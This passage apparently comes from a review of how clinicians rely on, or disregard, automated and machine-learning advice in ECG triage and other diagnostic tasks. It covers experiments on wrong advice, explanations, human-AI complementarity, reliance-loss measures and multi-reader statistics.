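The percentages measure different things from row to row, so they are only roughly comparable. The estimate from Goodacre and colleagues comes from ten doctors, and the one from Grundgeiger and colleagues rests on about 60 answers per condition, some of which earned half marks. In the 1983 experiment, the readers gave an answer before seeing the report, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Still, in all three cases the clinicians would have scored higher by copying the report, so too little deference was a larger problem than automation bias.

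Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that some physicians rejected the right diagnosis because they couldn't find the evidence for it on the tracing. Their eye-tracking results are compatible with this. Physicians who had the written diagnosis spent 32% of their viewing time on the segments that could confirm it, about the same as the 31% without it. The markings raised this share to 50%, but they improved accuracy less than the written diagnosis did, and viewing time didn't correlate with accuracy in any condition.

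Habit may be another reason. *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications for Computerised Interpretation* (2024) interviewed 23 clinicians in Britain's National Health Service, most of whom didn't trust the printed reading. One said that ignoring it was probably the first thing doctors learn about reading an ECG. Another described a tracing labelled "STEMI" on which they could not see a STEMI. This distrust is reasonable if the software often raises false alarms, but a clinician who brings the same habit to a better model will ignore good advice, particularly on the subtle tracings where the model might help most.

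### Planted errors and the software's own

Half of the single suggestions in Brno were wrong, whereas the software that Goodacre and colleagues tested made major errors on only 4% of ECGs. Seeing so many wrong suggestions may have made the fellows more suspicious than they would be at work, so the 37% acceptance rate could underestimate acceptance in a department whose software is usually right.

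Planted errors also occur on different ECGs from real software errors. Researchers can mislabel an easy tracing and correctly label a hard one, whereas clinicians and software tend to misread the same tracings. Hakacova, Trägårdh and colleagues (2012), in *Computer-based rhythm diagnosis and its possible influence on nonexpert electrocardiogram readers*, compared two automated systems with non-expert clinicians on heart-rhythm diagnoses. When the clinician was wrong, one system was right only 28% of the time and the other 25%. If the planted errors in Brno were spread evenly, fellows who would have misread an ECG received the right suggestion about half the time.

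Real software of that quality would therefore correct fewer mistakes than the Brno results imply. It would also overturn fewer correct readings, because more of its errors would occur on ECGs that the clinician was going to misread anyway. On those tracings, the danger is that the software's error matches the clinician's and makes them readier to act on it, as Southern and Arnsten found. The 2023 OMI score could instead give false reassurance. Most of the occlusions it missed had no diagnostic changes on the ECG, so a physician who found nothing on the tracing would then see a low score that seemed to confirm that reading.

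## Experiments with machine-learning advice

The computer interpretations printed on ECGs lead clinicians into some errors, but clinicians also ignore many correct interpretations. It is harder to tell whether they respond to machine-learning models in the same way, because few published experiments have shown clinicians a model's ECG output and reported what they did when it was wrong. The closest studies concern heart-muscle disease and rare ECG patterns, not blocked arteries. Most of the evidence on how clinicians respond to wrong advice comes from other diagnostic tasks, such as reading X-rays and tissue samples.

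### ECG readings with a model's output in view

In *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection*, six cardiologists each read 403 ECGs for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. A month later they read the same ECGs with the probability and yes-or-no answer from a model called MyoECG. Their accuracy rose from 64.6% to about 74%. The model alone scored 82.9%, so they would have been more accurate if they had always accepted its answer.

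Across the 2,418 pairs of readings, 317 wrong answers became right and 100 right answers became wrong. The main results don't show how many of these changes followed wrong output, and the totals don't show whether the cardiologists knew when to trust the model. Suppose every change was towards the model's answer, and the cardiologists' first answer was right in 200 of the roughly 414 readings where the model was wrong. They would then have abandoned half of the right answers that the model contradicted (100 of 200) and corrected about half of the wrong ones (317 of about 640). Someone who switched to the model's answer at random in half of all disagreements would produce about the same totals. If the cardiologists' first answer was right in more than 200 of the readings where the model was wrong, they were better than this at telling good output from bad.

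*Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (2026) describes another experiment, in simulated emergency conditions at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai. Cardiologists read ECGs with a model's five most likely ECG types as a reference. Their sensitivity for rare types rose from 46.9% to 71.4%, with a specificity of 99.7%. The setting is closer to triage, but the gain is averaged over cases where the list included the right type and cases where it didn't.

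Some ECG studies can't show the effect of wrong advice. The "algorithm" in the Würzburg experiment by Grundgeiger and colleagues was always right. *Pilot Study Comparing Emergency Physician and Artificial Intelligence-supported Interpretations of Electrocardiograms* (Gün, 2026) compared ChatGPT's readings with those of one emergency physician, who never saw ChatGPT's.

The most direct test of wrong AI advice on ECGs used a simulated AI. In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) asked 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Siena to diagnose 20 ECGs with advice that was correct for 70% of them. The first five pieces of advice were all correct, so that early errors wouldn't put the participants off. Twenty-one participants gave a diagnosis before they saw the advice. After seeing it, the novices in this group improved from 45% to 63%, but the experts improved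 only from 66% to 68%, slightly below the 70% they would have scored by copying every answer.

The other 23 participants saw the advice from the start and did considerably better. This difference is relevant to when a hospital should display a score, although the advice in both groups was a named diagnosis. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues later reported results in *Five Degrees of Separation* for 44 participants from the same hospital, with 20 ECGs from the same source and the same simulated accuracy. These appear to be the same data, so they shouldn't count as a second experiment.

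### Wrong advice in other diagnostic tasks

Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) ran a randomised study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure from written cases. Some saw output from a deliberately biased model. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw biased output with explanations, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

Of the non-ECG experiments, this is probably the closest to chest-pain triage, because the clinicians had to diagnose an acute illness. The errors were also systematic. An ECG model that regularly missed occlusions in patients with pacemakers would fail in a similar way, and a physician who saw only a few such patients a year might never notice. But the researchers chose the bias, so the 9.1 points aren't an estimate of how much harm a real model would do.

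Gaube and colleagues (2021) tested whether the apparent source of advice affects how doctors respond to it. They asked 265 doctors to assess chest X-rays using advice that was all written by humans but sometimes labelled as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) notes that wrong advice reduced accuracy whatever the label. But the doctors trusted advice labelled as a colleague's more than advice labelled as an AI's. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes this as a gap between perception and behaviour, so a survey in which physicians say they distrust AI is poor evidence that they will resist its advice.

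If the label matters little, the older experiments with printed ECG statements may still apply to AI advice, at least when the AI names a diagnosis.

Wrong advice had the largest effect in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described earlier. *Source-Dependent Deference* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Reading a mammogram, like reading an ECG, requires a quick judgement about a visual pattern. However, the radiologists were choosing between several neighbouring categories, where a small nudge is enough to change the answer. The decision to call a catheterisation team has larger and more obvious consequences, which may make physicians more careful.

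*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) is more useful for telling whether clinicians check a model's output or defer to it, because it reports what they did when they disagreed with the model. The clinicians assessed laryngeal disease from patients' voices, first alone and then with the model's output. Their accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0% when the model was right and fell from 38.6% to 29.9% when it was wrong.

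The clinicians adopted the model's answer in 39.2% of disagreements when the model was right and 30.2% when it was wrong. They seem to have had only a slight ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the difference could be due to chance. In the 102 assessments where the clinician was initially right and the model was wrong, the clinician switched to the model's answer 24 times (23.5%). Overall accuracy still improved by about seven points because the model was usually right.

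A physician looking at an ECG score of 0.93 has a similar problem, since it is hard to tell what the model has detected in either a voice or a subtle tracing. Clinicians can look at the larynx soon afterwards to check, but angiography is invasive and requires a team that may have to come in at night.

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with a model's help, and the model was wrong in 120 of them. The pathologists gave the same wrong answer as the model in 93 of those, or 78%. That percentage probably overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the model.

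Pathologists changed only 12 right answers to wrong ones, 0.2% of all the diagnoses. However, there were at most 39 cases in which the pathologist had been right and the model was wrong, so pathologists abandoned at least 31% of the right answers that the model contradicted. Some of the 12 changes may be ordinary inconsistency, because the two readings were four weeks apart. For ECG triage, these results suggest that an accurate model would cause few new errors, but that physicians would not reliably catch its mistakes.

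These experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of a ten-minute limit. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure didn't make experts follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Clinicians also fail to use good advice from learned models. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested a system that detects severe narrowing of the aortic valve from heart-ultrasound measurements. The system identified every case that independent experts had confirmed. Cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases, and their reporting changed little with the system's help, especially among the most experienced. Measurements are easier to check than a subtle ECG pattern, so a lack of visible evidence can't fully explain under-reliance.

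Several randomised trials of language models also suggest that physicians don't make full use of the help available. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise three of them:

- In 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own.
- In 2025, physicians with GPT-4 made better management decisions but took longer, and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.
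- In 2026, physicians improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but again they showed no automatic advantage over the AI alone.

These trials tested the effect of giving physicians access to a model, without planting errors in its advice, so they provide more evidence about under-reliance than about automation bias. They are also the least like ECG triage, because a language model can explain its reasons and answer questions, and a physician working through a written case has time to consider the explanations and answers.

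### Do explanations reduce over-reliance?

In the experiments so far, explanations have more often made advice persuasive, whether or not it was right, than served their intended purpose of helping clinicians notice when it was wrong.

In the Siena experiment, each piece of advice came with a written explanation. The participants thought the AI had generated these explanations, but a cardiologist had written them and had made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant. Cabitza and colleagues also ran a similar experiment in which 12 radiologists read 240 knee MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Its explanations were coloured maps of the regions that had most influenced it. The table shows accuracy when participants gave their own answer before seeing any advice.

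| Participants | Alone | With advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ECG, novices | 45% | 63% | 67% |
| ECG, experts | 66% | 68% | 69% |
| Knee MRI, less expert | 77% | 84% | 73% |
| Knee MRI, more expert | 81% | 85% | 80% |

Explanations eliminated the benefit of the advice for the radiologists, but there were only 12 radiologists, and the differences between these conditions weren't statistically significant. The ECG participants' accuracy rose slightly, perhaps partly because they looked at each tracing again. But in both experiments, participants who had an explanation were significantly more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. The ECG participants also accepted more of the right advice, so their accuracy didn't fall.

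In *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022), the ECG participants rated the wrong explanations nearly as highly as the right ones, and changed their answers only somewhat less often after reading the wrong ones. Chance could explain both differences. Cardiologists who can't reliably recognise a bad explanation of an ECG diagnosis are unlikely to catch a wrong diagnosis by reading its explanation.

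The results in other tasks are similar. Bokov and colleagues report that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased advice in Jabbour's experiment. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large experiment that included clinicians, written explanations led to severe over-reliance, although they could help when combined with maps of the important regions. Explanations were most useful when their correctness matched that of the advice. A convincing explanation of a wrong answer is therefore worse than a poor one, but designers can't easily ensure that a model's explanations are poor only when its advice is wrong.

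The format of explanations may matter too. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI* cites a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate and more willing to accept advice when explanations were based on features of the image than when they were based on comparisons to typical cases. This is some evidence for marking specific parts of an ECG. In Würzburg, however, many physicians found such markings distracting and hard to ignore, and some felt biased towards the marked segments.

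An ECG map also has to reflect what the model used. *From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) discusses an evaluation by Arends and colleagues of 12 methods for producing such maps from neural networks. Arends and colleagues tested, among other things, whether different methods agreed and whether the maps depended on what the model had learned. Across more than 1.5 million maps, they found limited reliability, and they advised caution in high-stakes settings. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* reports that clinicians find ECG maps "somewhat helpful", mainly as reassurance, and seldom change management because of them. Reassurance from an unreliable map could easily worsen automation bias.

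Some model outputs can look like evidence separate from the ECG. In *Translating Electrocardiograms to Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging Useful for Cardiac Assessment* (2024), a model turned ECGs into artificial heart-scan images. Six physicians assessed 111 people for cardiomyopathy, and the images notably improved the performance of the less senior ones. Because the images were made from ECGs and not from scans, a physician who treats one as confirmation of the ECG is counting the same evidence twice.

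### When the model uses features that experts cannot see

Physicians can check a score against the tracing only if they can see the relevant evidence. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* lists conditions that models are trained to detect but physicians don't traditionally diagnose from an ECG, such as weak pumping of the heart and high blood pressure in the lungs. An OMI model may likewise have learned signs of a blocked artery that cardiologists don't recognise. If so, a physician who rechecks the tracing and sees no sign of a blockage learns little about whether the score is right.

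In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with a positive score, 50 have an occlusion, roughly the proportion among positive scores in Sweden. The physician sees suspicious changes in 5 of the 50 patients without an occlusion and none in the other 45. The probability of an occlusion when the physician sees no suspicious changes depends on how many of the 50 patients with an occlusion have changes that the physician can recognise.

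| Occlusions with changes the physician can see | Occlusions where the physician sees nothing | Chance of occlusion after seeing nothing |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 45 of 50 | 5 | 5 ÷ 50 = 10% |
| 30 of 50 | 20 | 20 ÷ 65 = 31% |
| 10 of 50 | 40 | 40 ÷ 85 = 47% |

A hospital willing to accept four false alarms for each occlusion should call the catheterisation team when the chance of an occlusion is above 20%. A physician who sees no sign of occlusion on a flagged ECG has good reason to overrule the score if physicians can recognise 90% of the occlusions that the model flags, but should follow the score if they can recognise only 60% or 20%.

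When physicians disagree with a more accurate model, they should also expect to be wrong more often than it is. In the MyoECG experiment, if the cardiologists' mistakes were unrelated to the model's, the model was right in about 73% of their disagreements. If the cardiologists and the model tended to make mistakes on the same ECGs, the percentage was higher. On this view, deferring to a high score can be rational, and physicians who insist on seeing the evidence will miss patients the model would have found.

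*Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026) reports interviews with 12 physicians in Stockholm in early 2024. One said that AI can recognise patterns that are "extremely difficult for humans to identify". Another compared AI to troponin, a test that doctors use without a complete explanation of how it works. But some wanted to know which part of the ECG the algorithm had considered, and one wanted more solid evidence than an AI's suggestion before accepting a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation.

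One Stockholm physician also expected that if an AI called an ECG normal, "it would probably be normal". That attitude could lead to omission errors. None of the Stockholm physicians had used an AI model for ECGs in practice, so they were commenting on a hypothetical tool. The 23 British clinicians in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* valued explanations but didn't consider them essential if a system was accurate. Gaube's experiment suggests that physicians may behave differently from what they say.

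### What the clinician can still check

Physicians have much less reason to defer to the model when its score is low. In the Swedish study, a positive Queen of Hearts score multiplied the odds of an occlusion by about 53, but a negative score only halved them, because the model missed almost half of the occlusions. A physician who puts the chance of an occlusion at 40% because of visible ST elevation should lower it to about 24% after a negative score, which is still above the 20% threshold.

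This calculation treats the score and the physician's impression as independent evidence. If the model usually detects visible ST elevation, a low score on a tracing that shows it would be stronger evidence against an occlusion, so the true figure could be below 24%. Even so, one low score is not enough reason to dismiss clear ST elevation.

An invisible feature may also have nothing to do with the heart. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* warns that clinicians may be unable to tell whether a model is using real physiology, recording faults or peculiarities of its training data. Accuracy in a new hospital is some evidence that the model isn't relying on peculiarities of its training data. Physicians can often spot recording faults themselves, and if the trace is noisy or two electrodes were swapped, they can record another ECG and run the model again.

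The patient's history can help when the model wasn't given it, and it might have helped with many of the patients whose occlusions the 2023 OMI score missed. But history can also mislead. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* found this when doctors reread ECGs with a system that extracted key facts from patients' records. On average, each cardiologist gained 9.4 right answers and 7.2 wrong ones, and each trainee gained 6.9 right and 4.0 wrong. Overruling a score because of the history may therefore not improve the decision.

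A physician can also ask whether the patient resembles the people for whom the model works. In the MyoECG experiment, 64.5% of the ECGs came from patients with cardiomyopathy. In a hospital database where 0.9% of patients had the diagnosis, 4.6% of the model's positive results were correct at its preset cutoff. Following a positive result may therefore be sensible in a specialist clinic but wrong most of the time in general screening. The 2023 OMI study excluded patients whose STEMI was recognised before they reached hospital, so its results don't justify deferring to a low score when a patient has an obvious STEMI.

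When the score is high and the tracing looks unremarkable, new evidence is more useful than rereading the same ECG. The physician can repeat the ECG within minutes or call a cardiologist. Physicians who do either after checking the recording and the patient's history aren't deferring blindly, even if they see no ST changes. A wrong score on a clean tracing tests only whether physicians can see what the model missed, which they often can't for the hardest occlusions. Experiments on ECG scores should therefore include swapped electrodes, misleading histories and patients unlike those in the training data.

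## Measuring the clinician and the model as a team

In the MyoECG experiment, cardiologists did better with the model than without it, but worse than the model alone. A hospital needs all three results to judge a risk score. Comparing clinicians with and without the model shows whether the score helps them, and the model's own result shows whether they would have done better by copying it. Most studies of models for blocked arteries test clinicians and the model only separately.

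### Physicians against the model

Shroyer and colleagues (2025) asked 53 emergency physicians and 42 cardiologists in San Antonio, Texas, whether they would call the catheterisation team for each of 18 ECGs. Nine came from patients with an occlusion but no classic ST elevation, and nine from patients whose tracing resembled a heart attack but who had no occlusion. According to the counts in REBEL EM, an emergency-medicine blog, both groups were right about 66% of the time. The Queen of Hearts model classified 16 of 18 ECGs correctly, or 89%.

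No physician saw the model's answers, so the study doesn't show how accurate physicians would be with its help. *Accuracy of cath lab activation decisions for STEMI-equivalent and mimic ECGs*, on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, gives enough detail to calculate the upper and lower limits. The model misread two ECGs, an occlusion with left bundle branch block, which 14% of physicians read correctly, and a bulge in the heart wall, which 58% read correctly. If physicians changed an answer only when the model disagreed, they would average 93% by accepting all of its correct answers and none of its wrong ones. They would average 62%, worse than without the model, by accepting all of its wrong answers and none of its correct ones.

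The investigators also picked the ECGs by hand. The SGEM (2026), a podcast that appraises emergency-medicine research, objects that they chose ambiguous tracings and that half showed an occlusion, a far higher share than in an emergency department. Its guest, Amal Mattu, thinks a physician who missed that many occlusions at work would soon lose their job. The 66% therefore describes performance on difficult ECGs. Two of the study's authors helped train the model and hold shares in the company that makes it.

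In comments reproduced on the blog, cardiologist John Mandrola wonders whether doctors who have seen the patient and have the model's help would do better than the model alone. He doubts anyone will run that study. Shroyer's physicians could have answered part of the question by rereading the 18 ECGs with the model's output.

*Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Zimmerli, Dupre and colleagues, 2026) used ECGs that emergency physicians in Lausanne had found hard enough to send to a cardiologist. Of the 33 patients, 13 had an occlusion. Three interventional cardiologists misclassified 33% to 42% of the ECGs, compared with 24% for the model. The model found all 13 occlusions but also flagged 8 of the other 20 patients. A cardiologist who could recognise some of these false alarms would improve on the model, but none of the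 cardiologists saw its output when reading the ECGs.

### When every patient has already triggered an activation

ACC's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025) describes a study of 1,032 patients at three US hospitals, all of whom had triggered an emergency activation. Angiography and blood tests confirmed a STEMI in 601 and ruled it out in 431. The reported false-positive rate was 41.8% for standard triage and 7.9% for the AI model, Queen of Hearts.

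The 41.8% is 431 divided by 1,032. Patients without a heart attack could enter the study only if standard triage had raised a false alarm, so the study left out everyone whom triage had correctly not sent for emergency treatment. The study could therefore test whether the model would avoid those 431 false alarms, but not whether it would raise new ones in patients whom clinicians had judged correctly.

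The published false-alarm counts are inconsistent, but ACC's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* (2025) gives the model's specificity as 81%. That would mean it flagged about 82 of the 431 and cleared 349. In the Swedish emergency departments, the same model falsely flagged about 1% of patients without an occlusion. At that rate, screening another 35,000 such patients with it would create about as many false alarms as it avoided in the US study.

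The model detected 92% of the heart attacks on the first ECG, compared with 71% for standard triage, but the hospitals eventually activated the team for all 601 patients. If they had cancelled every activation that the model didn't support, they would have cancelled it for 48 patients with a heart attack, or about one for every seven false alarms avoided. The study also couldn't include heart attacks for which nobody had activated the team.

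Cooper and colleagues' study of false activations has the same restriction, as does a study of 117 patients for whom paramedics intended to activate the team. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, a review, summarises the second study, in which the model cut false activations by 34 percentage points relative to the paramedics' judgement. The review describes the US gains as "modeled rather than observed" because nobody used the model during care.

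### A team that beats clinicians but loses to the model

In this invented example, clinicians and a model each assess 1,000 patients with an occlusion and 10,000 without one.

| Who flags the patient | With occlusion | Without occlusion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both | 550 | 150 |
| Clinicians only | 50 | 550 |
| Model only | 250 | 350 |
| Neither | 150 | 8,950 |

Clinicians alone find 600 occlusions and raise 700 false alarms. The model alone finds 800 and raises 500 false alarms. Suppose the clinicians see the model's answers, and accept its advice 60% of the time when they are wrong and it is right, but give up their own answer 40% of the time when they are right and it is wrong.

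Among patients with an occlusion, the clinicians keep the 550 cases that both they and the model found. They gain 150 of the 250 that only the model found and keep 30 of the 50 that only they found, for a total of 730. Among patients without an occlusion, they keep the 150 false alarms they share with the model. They drop 330 of the 550 that only they raised, leaving 220, and adopt 140 of the 350 that only the model raised, for a total of 510.

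| Policy | Occlusions found | False alarms | Correct decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clinicians alone | 600 | 700 | 90.0% |
| Model alone, or full deference | 800 | 500 | 93.6% |
| Clinicians with the model | 730 | 510 | 92.9% |
| Act if either flags | 850 | 1,050 | 89.1% |
| Act only if both flag | 550 | 150 | 94.5% |

A study that compared clinicians with and without the model would report 130 more occlusions found and 190 fewer false alarms. Both gains are real, but if the clinicians had always followed the model, they would have found another 70 occlusions and avoided another 10 false alarms.

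Acting when either the clinician or the model flags an ECG finds the most occlusions. It finds 50 more than full deference to the model does, but raises 550 more false alarms, or 11 for each extra occlusion. A hospital that would accept only four false alarms per extra occlusion should prefer full deference. Accuracy, shown in the last column, is a poor guide to the choice because acting only when both flag an ECG gives the highest accuracy but misses 45% of occlusions.

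Real clinicians may respond differently to positive and negative advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined live use of a model that detects blood clots in the lungs, and reported that radiologists accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones. Suppose the clinicians in the example accepted 80% of correct and 60% of wrong negative advice, but only 40% of correct and 20% of wrong positive advice. They would find 670 occlusions and raise 330 false alarms, which means fewer false alarms than the model but 130 more missed occlusions. Averaging the switch rates over both kinds of advice would hide this difference.

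### Complementarity and overlapping errors

Complementarity means that the team performs better than either the clinician or the model alone. This is possible only if the clinician is sometimes right when the model is wrong. In the example, clinicians find 50 of the 200 occlusions that the model misses. If the model had also found those 50, the team could not have found more occlusions than the model alone by choosing between the clinician's answer and the model's.

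The errors in the example overlap more than they would by chance. If the misses were unrelated, the clinicians and the model would both miss 80 occlusions instead of 150, and a team that acted when either flagged an ECG would find 920. Real errors probably overlap too, though less when the clinician has information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history.

For the team to outperform the model, the clinician must make different errors from the model and also know when to overrule it. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) consider cases where the model is more accurate than the clinician and the clinician keeps any answer on which both agree. They prove that the team then outperforms the model if and only if clinicians are right more often than wrong when they overrule it.

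In the example, clinicians overrule the model in 130 patients with an occlusion and are right in 30. They overrule it in 430 patients without one and are right in 210, just under half. As a result, the team finds far fewer occlusions than the model and raises slightly more false alarms. If clinicians still gave up 40% of their correct answers, they would need to accept more than 88% of the model's correct advice to find more occlusions than it does, but only about 62% to raise fewer false alarms.

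Campagner and colleagues tested the condition on seven sets of clinical data, including the Siena ECG experiment. The Siena clinicians were right 59% of the time alone and 66% of the time with simulated advice, which was itself right 70% of the time. They abandoned only 12 of 83 correct readings when the advice was wrong, but they also accepted only 71 of the 173 suggestions that would have corrected their errors. If they had accepted 102 of those suggestions, they would have been more accurate than the advice.

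The team outperformed both the clinicians and the model in three of the seven datasets, and in all three the clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the model. In one of these, a study of spinal X-rays, orthopaedists were right 79% of the time and the model 78%, but together they reached 88%. In the other four datasets, the model was more accurate than the clinicians alone. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap" in which a strong model discourages clinicians from correcting it, but their counts fit under-reliance on the model better. Clinicians there kept about 85% or more of their right answers when the model was wrong, but rejected between 59% and 84% of its right corrections. They had all answered before seeing the advice, which may explain part of this.

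### How often teams beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g expresses the difference between groups in standard deviations.

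People and AI together did better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite one set of experiments in which people classified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI again 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

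This pattern is discouraging for difficult ECGs, on which models often outperform clinicians. But the experiments varied widely, from physicians reading scans to online workers judging reviews, so the average doesn't predict the result for a particular hospital. Using the better of two noisy results as the benchmark also makes it slightly too high, particularly in small experiments.

In October 2026, the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. Across 420 papers, they found much the same pattern. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because the other experiments hadn't tested the AI alone. AI agents carried out most of the review, and the researchers' own checks of it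 were small. The update is only indirect evidence about ECG scores because it excludes simple predictive models.

### Why good advice can fail to help

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, but showing radiologists the predictions didn't improve their average accuracy. They became more accurate when the predictions were confident and less accurate when the predictions were uncertain. Giving them the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, improved their accuracy.

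Some of the radiologists read each case under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings. Agarwal and colleagues used these repeated readings to compare how people update a probability with how they should. In simplified form:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from one's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which its output should multiply the odds of disease, given what the reader already knows. A reader who combines the evidence correctly gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own (d). The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own (b was smaller than d). They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

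Suppose a physician sees a slight ST change and puts the chance of an occlusion at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Across all patients, a positive score multiplies the odds by 10, so a physician who treats the score as independent of the ST change arrives at 10 to 4, or 71%. But if the score mostly reflects the same ST change, it might only double the odds, to 2 to 4, or 33%. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, counting the same evidence twice can make the reader worse off on average, whereas giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its benefit but never makes the reader worse off on average.

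They conclude that, unless readers can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. They measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists, since many of the conditions have no definitive test. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalysed their data and ran a separate experiment, and also found that people gave AI advice too little weight.

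A model should be easier to work with if its confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested people with AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence tracked whether they were right. The better the tracking, the more the team outperformed the better of its two members. The two judgements can also be combined by a rule, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

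### How well the team could have done

A team's result is easier to interpret when compared with the best result the available information allows. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define a baseline, the score of the better of the human and the AI alone, and a benchmark, the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and chooses which answer to follow. The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that combining the human and the AI could add.

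In the invented example, suppose each occlusion found adds four points and each false alarm subtracts one. The model scores 2,700 and the team 2,410. An ideal decision-maker who knew only the model's and the clinician's yes-or-no answers would do best to follow the model every time, so the clinician's answer would not improve the score.

In this example, two additional clues can guide the decision. Of the 600 patients whom only clinicians flagged, 100 have clear ST elevation, and 40 of those have an occlusion. Of the 600 whom only the model flagged, 200 have a noisy recording, and 20 of those have an occlusion. The ideal decision-maker follows the clinicians in the 300 cases with clear ST elevation or a noisy recording, and follows the model in the other 900 disagreements. This finds 820 occlusions with 380 false alarms, for a score of 2,900, with more occlusions found and fewer false alarms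 than the model alone.

The team scores 490 points less, and Guo and colleagues' method divides this loss into two parts. The team followed the model in only 640 of the 1,200 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker limited to following it 640 times would choose the best cases and score 2,666. Following the model too seldom therefore accounts for 234 points of the loss (the "reliance loss"), and following it in the wrong cases accounts for the other 256 (the "discrimination loss"). Encouraging clinicians to trust the score might recover some of the reliance loss, but recovering the discrimination loss would require them to recognise which scores to doubt.

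The method is harder to apply to real ECGs. Researchers need to know what each clinician could have seen, and they need enough cases to estimate how informative each clue was. They also have to decide how many false alarms they would accept to catch one occlusion, as they do when calculating net benefit.

### Multi-reader multi-case analysis

Accuracy in an experiment depends on which clinicians took part and which ECGs they read. Multi-reader multi-case analysis accounts for both. Several clinicians read the same ECGs, ideally with and without the score, and the analysis estimates how much the result would vary with other clinicians and other ECGs. For average accuracy, the uncertainty has roughly three parts:

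Variance = (variance between readers ÷ readers) + (variance between ECGs ÷ ECGs) + (remaining variance ÷ total readings)

In Shroyer's study, 53 emergency physicians each read the same 18 ECGs, and 65.6% of their 954 readings were accurate. If the readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this accuracy would run from about 63% to 69%. The published interval runs from 51% to 78% because it allows for many physicians reading the same ECGs. Recruiting more physicians to read those ECGs would barely narrow the interval, but using four times as many ECGs would roughly halve its width.

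The published interval for the model, 82% to 93%, looks much too narrow. A standard exact interval for 16 correct answers out of 18 runs from 65% to 99%. Eighteen readings by one model could not plausibly give a more precise estimate than 954 physician readings of the same ECGs.

A study can also have too few readers. The MyoECG experiment had 403 ECGs but only six cardiologists. Zimmerli and colleagues compared the model with the majority vote of three cardiologists (P = 0.02). This comparison treats the three as a single reader and doesn't account for how three others might have voted.

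Multi-reader analysis can't correct a biased reference standard. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, eight sleep specialists marked brief awakenings in overnight recordings. Both the AI and the specialists with AI outperformed the specialists alone, but they were scored against the clinical standard used to train the AI, which gave the AI an advantage.

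### Why the AUC doesn't describe a triage decision

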